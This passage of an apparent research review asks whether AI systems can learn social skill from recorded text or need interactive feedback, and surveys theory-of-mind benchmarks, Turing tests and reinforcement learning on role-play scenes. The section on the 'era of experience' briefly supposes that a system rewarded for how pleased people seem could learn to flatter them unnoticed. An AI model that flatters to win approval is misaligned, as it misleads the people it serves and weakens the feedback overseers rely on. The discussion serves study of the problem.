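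In their experiments, networks trained to imitate an expert at controlling a simulated walker did about as well on long runs as on short ones. Networks trained to imitate an expert at closing brackets in the right order did worse on longer strings, because longer strings required a more complex network to imitate the expert. Conversation is probably more like closing brackets than walking, since people return to things they said an hour earlier.

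Foster and colleagues also constructed cases in which interaction still helps a great deal. In one, which they call somewhat contrived, the expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but the second move can make up for a bad first one. A learner that receives corrections can give up on the first move and master the second. Similarly, someone who will never match a witty friend's opening lines can still learn what to say after a dull one.

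The copier must be able to represent what the expert does, and this is the condition most likely to fail for social skill. A host may respond to a tone of voice or to something that happened last week. If the transcript contains neither, no copier can work out from it exactly what the host would do.

### Mistaking one's own words for evidence

Copying causes a further problem when the expert has information that the copier lacks. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so in every recording the opened box contains the prize. A model trained on the recordings has no information about where the prize is, so it chooses at random. If it chooses box 1, it then predicts with certainty that the prize is there, because the prize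 was there whenever the expert chose box 1, but the correct probability is still one half.

Such cases are common in social life. People who open a conversation with condolences usually know that somebody has died. A model that happens to open with condolences may continue as if somebody had died, because condolences in its training data nearly always followed a death. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer replies that the menu has tacos instead, and the chatbot agrees, but it lists cheeseburgers again when the customer asks a second time.

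They also simulated a gambler with five slot machines, one that paid out 75% of the time and four that paid out 25% of the time. An expert who knew which machine was best played it 60% of the time. A model that imitated this expert and treated its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of three twenty-round runs, while a model that learned only from the payouts ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three. Three runs are only an illustration, but the exact calculation behind them shows that a learner should draw conclusions only from the results of its choices, not from the choices themselves.

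To train a model to do this, Ortega and colleagues have the expert show what the right action would have been in situations the model's own actions produced. DAgger collects the same kind of answers, but for a different reason. A copier that can predict the expert's actions exactly gains little from DAgger. If the expert acts on hidden information, a bigger model or more recordings won't remove the false inferences. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem to remove these inferences in general using only recordings.

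The effect is small when the conversation soon reveals what was hidden. For example, if the model offers condolences and the other person asks, "Who died?", the model has good reason to stop offering them. The effect also depends on whose behaviour the recordings show. In the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, the expert began each episode without knowing how the variables were connected and found out in full view of the learner, so the expert had no hidden knowledge that could cause false inferences. Recordings of people getting to know each other may therefore be safer for a model to copy than recordings of old friends.

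### Choosing what to ask

Computer scientists have shown how much asking questions can help a learner work out a finite automaton, which is a machine with a limited number of internal states. It reads a sequence of symbols, may change state after each one, and ends with a yes or a no. If the machine were a very predictable host, the symbols would be the guest's remarks, the states would be the host's moods, and the final answer would be whether the guest gets another invitation.

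Dana Angluin proved in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) that a learner can efficiently identify any finite-state machine by asking a teacher two kinds of question. It can ask whether the machine accepts a particular sequence. It can also propose a complete description of the machine, and the teacher either confirms it or gives a sequence for which the description is wrong.

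The learner assumes that two opening sequences lead to the same state until it finds a continuation that has different results after each. For example, it may assume that a host is in the same mood after two jokes as after one. It then tries another joke after each opening. If the host takes offence in only one case, the moods were different. Each counterexample from the teacher reveals at least one state the learner had missed, so the learner can't give more wrong descriptions than there are states. If an approximately correct description is enough, random examples can replace the teacher's counterexamples, but the learner must still be able to ask about sequences it chooses.

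Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989) considers a learner that cannot ask questions and receives only random sequences, each marked yes or no. It shows that no efficient method can do even slightly better than guessing on every finite automaton, unless there is also an efficient way to break RSA encryption or solve certain related problems. A moderate number of examples contains enough information to identify the automaton approximately, but working it out from them would take far too long.

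This contrast is the clearest theoretical case for acting, but it applies only partly to people. The hardness result concerns the most difficult automata, and human moods did not evolve to hide secrets, as ciphers are designed to do. Stored text also differs from a random sample because it includes many questions that people asked and the answers they received. Acting is also harder with people, because Angluin's learner can start again from the beginning for every question, whereas nobody can repeat a dinner with a host who has forgotten the first one. Asking can also change the answer, because a person who hears "Would you mind if I teased you?" is then prepared for teasing.

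Even so, recordings of socially skilled people may lack the most useful questions. Foster and colleagues describe a task with a situation that reveals which of two experts the learner should imitate. The experts never enter it, because they already know what to do. Neither a copier nor DAgger makes use of it, but a learner that deliberately enters it finds out almost at once which expert to imitate. Similarly, old friends of the host's sister never ask whether she minds being teased, so a newcomer who copied them perfectly wouldn't ask either.

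### Evidence from two sets of games

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes an impressive example of learning to act from recordings. Its system, Dreamer 4, learned to get a diamond in the video game Minecraft without interacting with the game. The task requires gathering materials, making a series of tools and digging, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

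Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid players. It first learned to predict how the screen would change after each action. Next it learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards, which the researchers derived from events marked in the recordings. Finally it used reinforcement learning to practise inside its own predictions.

The researchers then ran it in the real game for 1,000 hour-long episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven episodes. A system that only imitated the same players, built on Google's Gemma 3 model, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice helped more at the harder stages, although none of it took place in the real game.

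An earlier version of Dreamer learned by playing the game itself, without any human data. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every copy trained this way discovered diamonds within 100 million steps. Comparing the two results can't show how much practising in the game helps, because this one counts a diamond found at any point in training and the other counts only one found in a given hour.

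Dreamer 4 complicates the division between passive data and interactive feedback, because its predicted game responded to the system's actions but was learned entirely from recordings. Those recordings included the players' mouse and keyboard actions, which ordinary videos lack. The lack may not matter much, because when Hafner and colleagues withheld the actions for all but 100 hours, the model's predictions of the effects of actions kept 85% of the benefit of the full records on one measure of image accuracy and all of it on another. Transcripts aren't missing the actions at all, since they record what each person said.

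A system could similarly practise conversation with simulated people, using what it has learned to predict how they would respond. But people would be harder to simulate than Minecraft, which has fixed rules. Dreamer 4's predictions took account of only the last 9.6 seconds, while a simulated friend might have to remember an insult for a month. Practice would also reinforce any errors in the system's predictions. A system that had learned from the bottom row of the quarrel table would practise with simulated people who forgave 78% of apologies, and it would become more and more inclined to apologise.

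The other experiment measured how much people gain from written advice when they can also practise. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, studied 120 people playing ten simple video games whose rules they had to discover. A third had only their own experience. The others also received advice written by an earlier player, either a human or a computer model. With human advice, the median number of attempts needed fell from 4 to 2.25.

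Advice helped most in games with obscure rules or several dangers, and least in games that mainly required motor skill, such as shooting down missiles. If the pattern carries over to social life, written advice should work well for passing on norms and warnings, such as not to mention the host's job, but poorly for teaching someone to time a joke. The study doesn't show what people could learn from advice alone, because everyone who received it also played.

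Experience matters even when advice is plentiful, because advice can be wrong. About 11% of the human messages contained errors, including a false warning that green blocks were dangerous. The human player who received it and the computer model both avoided green blocks completely for the first three rounds, while other players touched them about five times on average. False warnings are hard to correct because people who believe them avoid the action that would disprove them. For example, someone who has read that a colleague hates small talk may never find out that this is false.

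### The argument for an era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) make the broadest recent case for learning by acting. They argue that AI systems have nearly exhausted what human data can teach in fields such as mathematics, coding and science, and that systems which only imitate people are unlikely to surpass them in many important areas. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits. People moved beyond such ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton think machines must do the same.

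They expect future systems to learn continuously over months or years instead of starting fresh with each conversation. This matters for adapting to particular people, which a system can't learn from recordings of strangers. They also want rewards to come from an action's consequences instead of an expert's opinion of it beforehand. An expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but someone who has eaten the cake knows whether it was good. Much of the feedback that developers give language models comes from people who judge a response without seeing its effects. For example, a rater may think a condolence message is kind without knowing how a widow would feel when she read it.

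The argument is weaker for social skill than for science, because matching capable humans socially would already be a success. Silver and Sutton themselves accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities competently.

A common reply is that imitation and experience complement each other. Silver and Sutton's own main example supports this. AlphaProof, a system that won a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. Social practice would be much harder to scale up in this way because people, unlike a proof checker, respond slowly and inconsistently and easily tire of being practised on.

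Another reply concerns what the rewards would teach. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* agrees that powerful future systems will probably have more in common with MuZero, a game-playing program from 2019, than with language models. But it strongly disputes that researchers know, even in outline, how to make such systems follow human commands or care about human welfare. For example, a system rewarded for how pleased people seem may learn to comfort them or to flatter them, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

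Silver and Sutton propose using feedback from users to adjust the rewards over time, so that a badly chosen goal can be corrected when people show signs of concern. They admit that this offers no guarantee. It also depends on people noticing that something is wrong, and users who enjoy being flattered may not complain.

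## Which social skills have language models learned from text?

Language models are a practical test of how much social skill a machine can learn from recordings. Base models provide the cleanest evidence because they have only been pretrained, whereas post-training can add feedback.

### How stored text can teach interaction

Much stored text records people responding to each other. A forum thread may contain a tactless remark, the complaint it provoked and the apology. Recordings of skilled hosts lack such mistakes and recoveries.

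Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026), in *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*, tested how much such corrections help. They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, on recorded routes across a 20-by-20 grid where some squares carried a heavy penalty. In some recordings, an expert avoided the penalty squares. In others, a novice who didn't know about the penalty squares moved onto them, and the expert took over after two moves in a row on those squares.

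Networks trained only on the expert's routes learned to avoid the penalty squares, but when the researchers started them on one, they couldn't produce even a valid route to the goal. Networks trained on the corrected novices sometimes found the best way out and more often found a valid one, but they had also learned from the novices to walk into penalty squares.

The researchers largely solved this problem by putting one marker before the novice's moves and another before the expert's. With only 500 purely expert routes among 100,000 recordings, networks trained with markers chose the best route past the penalty squares about 30% of the time, while networks trained without markers almost never did. The networks trained with markers failed if the test didn't also start with the expert marker, but marking only some of the recordings made them less dependent on it.

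A grid is far simpler than a conversation, but the internet has its own signs of expertise, such as votes, reputations and other users' reactions. A model that picks up on these could learn from other people's mistakes without repeating them, but one that misses them may learn to be rude as well as to apologise from the same threads.

### Manners and feelings

Current models do well on stories that depend on norms. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 on the Strange Stories, a psychological test in which readers explain why a character said or did something. All four correctly explained every lie, joke, pretence, white lie and misunderstanding, so they should also be able to explain the polite fib about the scarf.

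Only GPT-5 also got full marks for sarcasm and double bluffs. In one story, a boy spills flour while cleaning the kitchen, and his father remarks on how clean everything is. Claude and Grok-3-mini considered sarcasm but answered that the father hadn't yet noticed the mess. The test contains few stories, and models only have to explain a white lie, which is easier than deciding whether to tell one.

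*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on passages from real counselling sessions, emotional support chats and attempts at persuasion. The models had to choose from four options what a speaker felt, believed, wanted, intended or knew, and how far the speaker trusted the other person. Most models were right at least 80% of the time. They had particular difficulty with trust, which builds up over many turns and which people seldom put into words.

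### The quarrel over false beliefs

Researchers have argued most about theory of mind. In the standard false-belief test, someone puts an object in one place and leaves, another person moves it, and the test-taker must say where the first person will look for it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks of this kind for Michal Kosinski. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

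Tomer Ullman then showed that small changes to the tasks could undo this success. In one task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so the character could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often missed that such changes removed the false belief. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a wider range of tests. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) cites that study as showing that large commercial models can match adults.

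Newer models handle most of Ullman's changes. De Haan and colleagues wrote 14 new items on the same principles, in case the models had seen the originals. Claude scored 10 out of 14 and GPT-5 scored 9.5, and both lost points mainly on the same two kinds of item. In one item, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and someone moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But nobody had hidden the flower, so Adu would presumably see it after school. De Haan and colleagues suspect that such changes are obvious only to someone who can picture the room.

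On the unchanged test, GPT-5 is less biased than people. Adults who know where an object really is tend to overestimate the chance that an uninformed character will look there. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 showed no such bias and gave a probability of almost 100% to the place where the character should expect the object to be.

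Harder tests ask what one person thinks another person thinks. At the dinner, for example, the host's sister might wonder whether the host realises that the guests know about the job. But adding names to a question doesn't always make it harder. If four people watch someone move a cake and all know that the others saw it, the answer to "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" is where the cake is. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2.5% of the four-person questions in one older test required a separate event for each person's belief.

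They wrote 1,000 questions without this shortcut and had four recent models answer them without reasoning first. Average accuracy fell from 73.5% on questions about one person's belief to 44.6% when the belief was nested across two people and 20.0% across four. The best model, GPT-6 Sol, fell from 92% to 32.5%. When the models could reason first, their average on four-person questions about written narratives rose to 60.5%. In a small pilot, people got 33% of the questions right overall and 7% of the four-person ones, but they weren't allowed to reread the stories. Very deep nesting is therefore a poor measure of ordinary social skill. The drop from one person to two matters more, because people often need to know what someone else thinks they know.

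Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked inside a model to see how it solved the classic task. One group of components tracked whether a representation, such as a belief, had diverged from the current state of the world, and another group retrieved the answer. The mechanism wasn't specific to minds, since it also played a part in tasks about outdated photographs. This counts against the idea that the model had merely memorised the story format, though the model may also use some machinery specific to beliefs. A general mechanism isn't necessarily a handicap in dealing with people, since a guest can use any mental process to keep track of what the host hasn't heard and still be tactful.

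### What pretraining provides

Base models, which have not been trained to converse, have some of this ability. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 192 short passages to 41 base and post-trained models with published parameters. In half of the passages, the character saw the object move, so a model could not score well by always answering as if the character's belief were false. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the object's two locations. The models averaged 56.4%, little better than guessing, and the best scored 74.5%. The 613 human participants, who read one passage each, averaged 82.7%.

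Versions of OLMo 2 13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, did best, and its base version was among the top performers. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Post-training made no significant difference to overall accuracy once the researchers accounted for model size.

Size helps only if a model has also been trained on enough text. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested copies of models saved at different points in pretraining. Models from the Pythia family, which were trained on about a tenth as much text as OLMo 2, stayed at chance whatever their size. The smallest OLMo 2 model didn't improve either, despite training on much more text. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and only late in pretraining.

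Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a similar delay. OLMo 2 had a good command of grammar after 0.05% of its training text, but did better than chance on questions about false beliefs only after 12.5%. This may be because every sentence provides evidence about grammar, while far fewer depend on what each person knows.

Their results at the end of pretraining also show that the ability is fragile. The table gives the share of correct answers for three base versions of OLMo 2, with model size in billions of parameters.

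| Did the character see the move? | How the last sentence begins | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | "X thinks the book is in the ..." | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| No | "X goes to get the book from the ..." | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| Yes | "X thinks the book is in the ..." | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| Yes | "X goes to get the book from the ..." | 100% | 90% | 75% |

When the sentence describes an action, the 7B model almost always names the object's real location, whether or not the character knows it. Its 100% score therefore doesn't show understanding. After the word "thinks", the 13B model usually predicts a false belief, even for a character who watched the object being moved.

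The likely cause is how people use the word "thinks". Someone who says "Alex thinks the shop is open" often suspects that it's shut, and would otherwise say that Alex knows. The model has learned this pattern but applies it too widely. Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" also made human participants more likely to assume a false belief, and the size of the effect was within the range they saw in models. But what the character had seen affected people more than it affected any of the models.

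OLMo 2 13B also made a less humanlike error on Rivière and colleagues' passages. The character who moved the object always knows where it is, but when the other character had missed the move, the model became more likely to predict that the mover would look in the old place. It was tracking that one of the characters lacked the information, but it didn't reliably track which one.

### What later training adds

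Post-training helps somewhat. Rivière and colleagues found that it helped OLMo 2 13B most on sentences that describe an action by someone with a false belief. These sentences are the hardest for base models and the best test of theory of mind, because no word in them reveals the answer. But Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that post-training made the largest OLMo 2 model worse at passages in which the character had seen everything.

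Letting models reason before they answer brings bigger gains. Developers encourage this through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, Claude scored 10 out of 14 on the modified stories with reasoning and 7 without. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Without reasoning, Claude first answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, but corrected this when asked why.

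De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning helps models find answers more reliably but doesn't give them a new kind of social understanding. If they are right, this supports the case for passive data, because much of the training that encourages models to reason rewards correct mathematics and working code, so any knowledge of people must come from elsewhere. Some of it could come from human ratings, which Claude's developers also use.

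The effect also depends on whether a model can reason before answering. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested models trained to reason, but measured only the probabilities of the possible last words, without letting the models reason first. In this test, the reasoning training made the models worse at the hardest false-belief sentences.

### Have the models seen the answers?

Psychologists have published the false-belief test and its variants many times, so a model may score well by recalling them. Kouwenhoven and colleagues could check this for OLMo 2 because its developers publish its training data. They searched the data and found none of the 192 test passages, so the base models' scores can't come from memorised answers to these items.

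The search can't rule out that the models learned the general plot, since their training data surely contains many stories in which somebody moves an object without another person knowing. Claude's answer about the flower, which even named the test, shows how recognising a plot can mislead a model. A similar error may explain why larger models do worse when the character has seen the move.

Such leakage is a bigger problem for some conclusions than for others. Someone who learns from novels that people look for things where they left them has learned something true about people. But a model may know this about marbles and baskets and fail to apply it to anything else. The best check is to try the model on everyday situations that look nothing like the test.

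### Knowing what people think, and using it

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 such stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips inside, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the till. The questions for the models were whether Mary knew about the mould, whether she would pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable.

Leading models answered more than 95% of the questions about awareness correctly. They did much worse at predicting behaviour, and a later version of the study found that GPT-5's score also dropped by at least 30 points. GPT-3.5 chose the right behaviour only 7.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It usually predicted that people would act on facts they had no way of knowing. OpenAI's o1-preview did best at 84.1%, probably because it reasoned before answering. Most models did worst at judging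 whether the behaviour was reasonable, the closest of the three questions to a test of norms.

A model with this gap might say, if asked, that the host doesn't realise the guests have heard about the job, but still suggest opening the evening with condolences. *Position* (2024) calls predicting what others will do "literal theory of mind" and choosing good actions in response "functional theory of mind". It argues that most tests measure only the literal kind.

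The gap remained in October 2026, at least in small models. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B was right about what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Reminding the model to consider the character's mental state raised the second figure to 63.2%, and brief extra training on a related question with its answer raised it to 69.7%. Much of the failure was therefore in applying what the model could already work out, though the reminder didn't close the gap.

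Results for larger models differ from test to test. Yadav and colleagues gave models a description of a speaker's state of mind, without the conversation, and asked which of four continuations fitted it. Gemini 3 Pro was right about 83% of the time, but most of the other models, including many that had done well at inferring the state of mind, scored close to or below the 25% expected from guessing. A professional answered all 20 questions in a sample correctly. The task is artificial, however, because people in a conversation can remember what was said. The models improved steadily as the researchers restored the conversation.

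GPT-5 did much better on a test in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026). The models had to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms, without telling the characters anything. For instance, to leave someone with a false belief about where a clock is, a model must let them see it in one place and move it after they leave. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to beat the 40 human participants, though its results varied more than theirs across settings such as a hospital or a wedding.

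The researchers also turned each task into questions about a finished story. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better at the questions than at the tasks, but GPT-5 did about equally well at both. So the gap between questions and tasks depends on the model and the task, and isn't a fixed property of systems that learn from text. Developers have since released stronger models than these. GPT-5's failures on *SimpleToM* suggest that the hard part is noticing that somebody's knowledge matters when nothing in the task points to it.

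### Passing for human in conversation

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge chat with a model and a human at the same time for five minutes. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a humanlike character, so they usually mistook the real person for the machine. Llama-3.1-405B, with the same instructions, got 56%. GPT-4o, a baseline, got 21%, slightly less than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

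*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) concludes that a language model passed an imitation test, although the researchers, based in Finland, had expected their language and culture to make imitation harder. In the 36 games it reports, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with three undecided.

More time may help judges tell a model from a human. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) set no time limit, and only one participant took the model for a human. But they published before GPT-4.5 came out, so the model may have done worse because it was older, rather than because the conversations were longer.

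These tests show that models can keep up the give and take of a short conversation, including judging when to joke and how long a reply should be. They are weaker evidence of whether a model treats people well. A judge may decide that a partner is human because they are curt or evasive, and might become suspicious of one who is unusually patient and considerate. The tests also don't isolate what GPT-4.5 learned from text, since it had been through post-training.

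### Adapting to one opponent

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested how well models and 251 human participants adapted to a particular opponent in two repeated games. In one game, rock paper scissors, the opponents were programs that differed in how deeply they reasoned about the player's next move. GPT-5 adjusted to each type of opponent and outperformed the humans.

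In the other game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 did about as well as people, and older models did worse. GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5 points a round, but when the researchers asked it to predict the employer's choice before making its own, it earned 27.8, about as much as the human players. As with the reminders in Saxena and colleagues' study, the model did better when prompted to think about the other side.

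The models adapted by using the record of earlier rounds in their instructions, without any change to their parameters. This supports the idea that training can teach a general method for learning about individuals. But a program that plays for points is much easier to read than a person, because every round ends with a clear result, whereas the host's sister may laugh politely at a joke that hurt her.

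### Voices and faces

Models are weaker when timing and tone matter. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a Turing test of systems that listen and reply in speech, in which judges classified the dialogues correctly about 73% of the time. Judges who read typed messages in the Finnish games did little better than chance. The studies used different models and methods, but the contrast fits the view that speech contains cues that text lacks.

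Nine AI models also did poorly at judging the same spoken dialogues. They averaged only 45%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63%. Several classified nearly all of the dialogues as conversations between two humans. Still images seem to be less of a problem, because GPT-5 did about as well on the false-belief test with images as with text. But still images don't test whether a model notices timing, such as a pause that lasts half a second too long.

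## How much do language models gain from feedback on their conversations?

A language model that has only been pretrained can complete a condolence letter, but it gets no feedback on how the recipient reacts. Post-training adds feedback, though usually from someone other than the recipient. Nearly all the models that score highest on tests of social skill have had post-training, so their scores don't show how much of that skill came from feedback and how much from pretraining text.

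### How a rating changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to the same message, and training makes the better-scored ones more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, takes each reply's score, subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. Suppose a model writes eight replies to a host who has just lost a job, and a rater gives two of them 1 and the other six 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The two good replies get (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 and the others get −0.58. These numbers determine how strongly training favours or discourages each reply.

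If all eight replies score 0, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. A model that writes a good reply 20% of the time has an 83% chance of writing at least one in a group of eight, but the chance falls to 8% if only 1% of its replies are good. This kind of training therefore works best on things the model can already do occasionally.

Feedback may select a skill the model already has or teach it a new one. If it mostly selects, people who think recordings are enough are largely right, because the model learned the skill from text. But selection and teaching are hard to separate, because many small selections can add up to behaviour the original model would almost never have produced. A comment such as "don't joke, she's still upset" can also teach more than a score, because it specifies what to change.

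### One million words or 410 million

*Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text a model needs before feedback helps it tell stories. The researchers pretrained small models on between 20 million and 900 million words. Each model then continued the same fairy-tale opening about 331,000 times. A larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored every story for readability, coherence and creativity. The reward combined these scores with a bonus for length.

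After this interactive training, which used one million words of input, a model pretrained on 90 million words told better stories than one pretrained on 500 million words without feedback.

The comparison includes only the words that the model being trained received. That model also wrote about 20 million words, and the feedback stage took 20 hours on a graphics chip, compared with less than 10 hours for pretraining on 900 million words. The model that gave the rewards also gave the final scores, so part of the gain may come from learning to write what that particular model scores highly.

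The results fit the view that feedback selects among abilities a model already has. With feedback, the model pretrained on only 20 million words learned to write longer stories, but their quality stayed close to zero. Mayer Martins and colleagues put the minimum pretraining needed at between 20 and 50 million words. Feedback barely changed the models' grammar, but in the model with the most pretraining, it raised accuracy at keeping track of things in a story from 30.3% to 33.1%.

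A much larger experiment on political conversation also suggests that models can learn enough from text to do something well and still need further training to do it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that post-training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and concluded that such training was likely to matter more than making models larger.

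### Role-play with hidden goals

Much of the research on training models for social tasks uses SOTOPIA, a set of 90 role-played scenes in which two characters hide their goals from each other. In one scene, Sam wants to persuade Mia to join a trip she has already turned down.

In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on new scenes of this kind. GPT-4 invented the scenes, played both characters in example conversations, and rated from 0 to 10 how far each character achieved its goal. Mistral learned to imitate the highly rated conversations. It then held conversations with itself and trained on the best of those.

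By GPT-4's ratings, Mistral's average score on the original 90 scenes rose from 5.07 to 7.62, equal to GPT-4's own score. Imitation alone raised it to 7.27, about 86% of the gain, while training only on its own best conversations raised it to 5.83. Most of the improvement therefore came from copying GPT-4's recordings, although GPT-4 had itself been trained with feedback.

Some of the gain may also have come from learning to take part in the conversation. In one scene about preventing violence, Mistral stayed engaged in only 22% of conversations before this training. After both stages of training, it offered more alternatives to violence than GPT-4 did, but this comparison is based on nine conversations per model.

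*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train another small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It rewarded individual lines, because a failed conversation can contain good remarks and a successful one can contain poor remarks. GPT-4o read each finished conversation and judged how much every line had contributed to the speaker's goal, the relationship and learning something new. A second model learned to predict each line's score from the conversation up to that line, and its predictions served as the rewards.

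The trained model did much better when GPT-4o could see what came next in the conversation before scoring each line. On 14 especially hard scenes, the model trained this way scored 7.81 for achieving its goals. Without that hindsight, it scored 6.69, slightly below the 6.76 achieved by imitation alone. Rewarding only the relationship improved goal scores as much as rewarding only the goal, which suggests that getting on with people helps a character get what it wants.

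Both studies also asked people to rate conversations from the hard scenes. The table gives average goal scores out of 10. The model rater was GPT-4 in 2024 and GPT-4o in 2025, and the conversation partners also differed, so scores can only be compared with others from the same year.

| Year | System | Model's rating | Human rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4, without extra training | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |
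| 2024 | Mistral, after both stages | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| 2025 | Qwen, trained by the 2024 method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
| 2025 | Qwen, rewarded for goals only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
| 2025 | Qwen, rewarded for all three | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

GPT-4 rated the trained Mistral almost as highly as GPT-4 itself, but human raters scored Mistral nearly a point lower than GPT-4. Wang and colleagues concluded that model raters overestimate models trained specifically for social interaction. They also found that the gap between GPT-4's and people's ratings grew as training raised the scores GPT-4 gave.

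Yu and colleagues argue that their own gains are genuine because they held up with five partner models, five model raters and human judges. The human ratings only partly support this. Between the 2024 method and the full 2025 method, GPT-4o's rating rose by 0.97 and the human rating by 0.48. The last step, which added rewards for relationships and knowledge, raised GPT-4o's rating by 0.60 but the human rating by only 0.09.

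A successor, *SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), divides the credit among lines using the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. A line's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over every order in which the lines could join the conversation. In the paper's example, which has three lines and so six possible orders, the second line adds 1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6, so its value is 0.9. To estimate what each combination of lines is worth, the method simulates how the conversation might continue from there.

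Feng and colleagues' model scored 7.18 on the hard scenes with GPT-4o as its partner. They report this as a 7.5% improvement on *Sotopia-RL*, but they compare it with their own rerun of that method, which scored 6.68. The original paper's score was 7.17, so it isn't clear that the new method is better. The model also scored 18% lower with Gemini 3 Pro as its partner than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It may have learned habits that work only on certain partners, or stronger partners may concede less in a negotiation.

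OpenAI's o1 and other reasoning models scored lower on the same tests, which Feng and colleagues took as a sign that social intelligence and analytical reasoning require different abilities. But Yu and colleagues mention another trained system that reasons before each line and scored 7.50 on the hard scenes. Reasoning may help in conversation if a model has practised it on social problems, not only on mathematics and code.

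### Learning from a teacher's comments

People often explain what they want a piece at a time. In 2025 Philippe Laban and colleagues reported that models do much worse in such conversations than when they receive the whole task at once. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, found the same weakness in Gemma 3 12B. It solved 92.0% of a set of mathematics problems when it received each one in full, but 62.7% when the details arrived over several turns. On programming problems its score fell from 76.3% to 51.5%.

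Social meta-learning means learning how to learn from other people. To train this skill, Cook and colleagues gave a "student" model a mathematics problem and up to four turns to solve it. A "teacher" model that knew the correct answer commented on each failed attempt without revealing the solution. The student received a reward only if it got the answer right within those turns. The teacher could be a copy of the student, because the teacher's advantage came from knowing the answer.

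Training with feedback raised Gemma's score from 62.7% to 69.9% on math problems whose details were revealed gradually. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model had one attempt and received no comments, raised it only to 63.7%. Training with feedback also narrowed the gap between Gemma's scores on problems shown in full and problems revealed gradually, but only from 29 points to 24.

The training also produced evidence that feedback can teach models a general ability to use help, in addition to any knowledge of mathematics. Student models trained on four-turn conversations kept improving over ten turns, and those trained on mathematics made better use of comments about code. Models trained by standard reinforcement learning with four times as many attempts per problem did equally well on the first turn but fell behind as the conversation continued.

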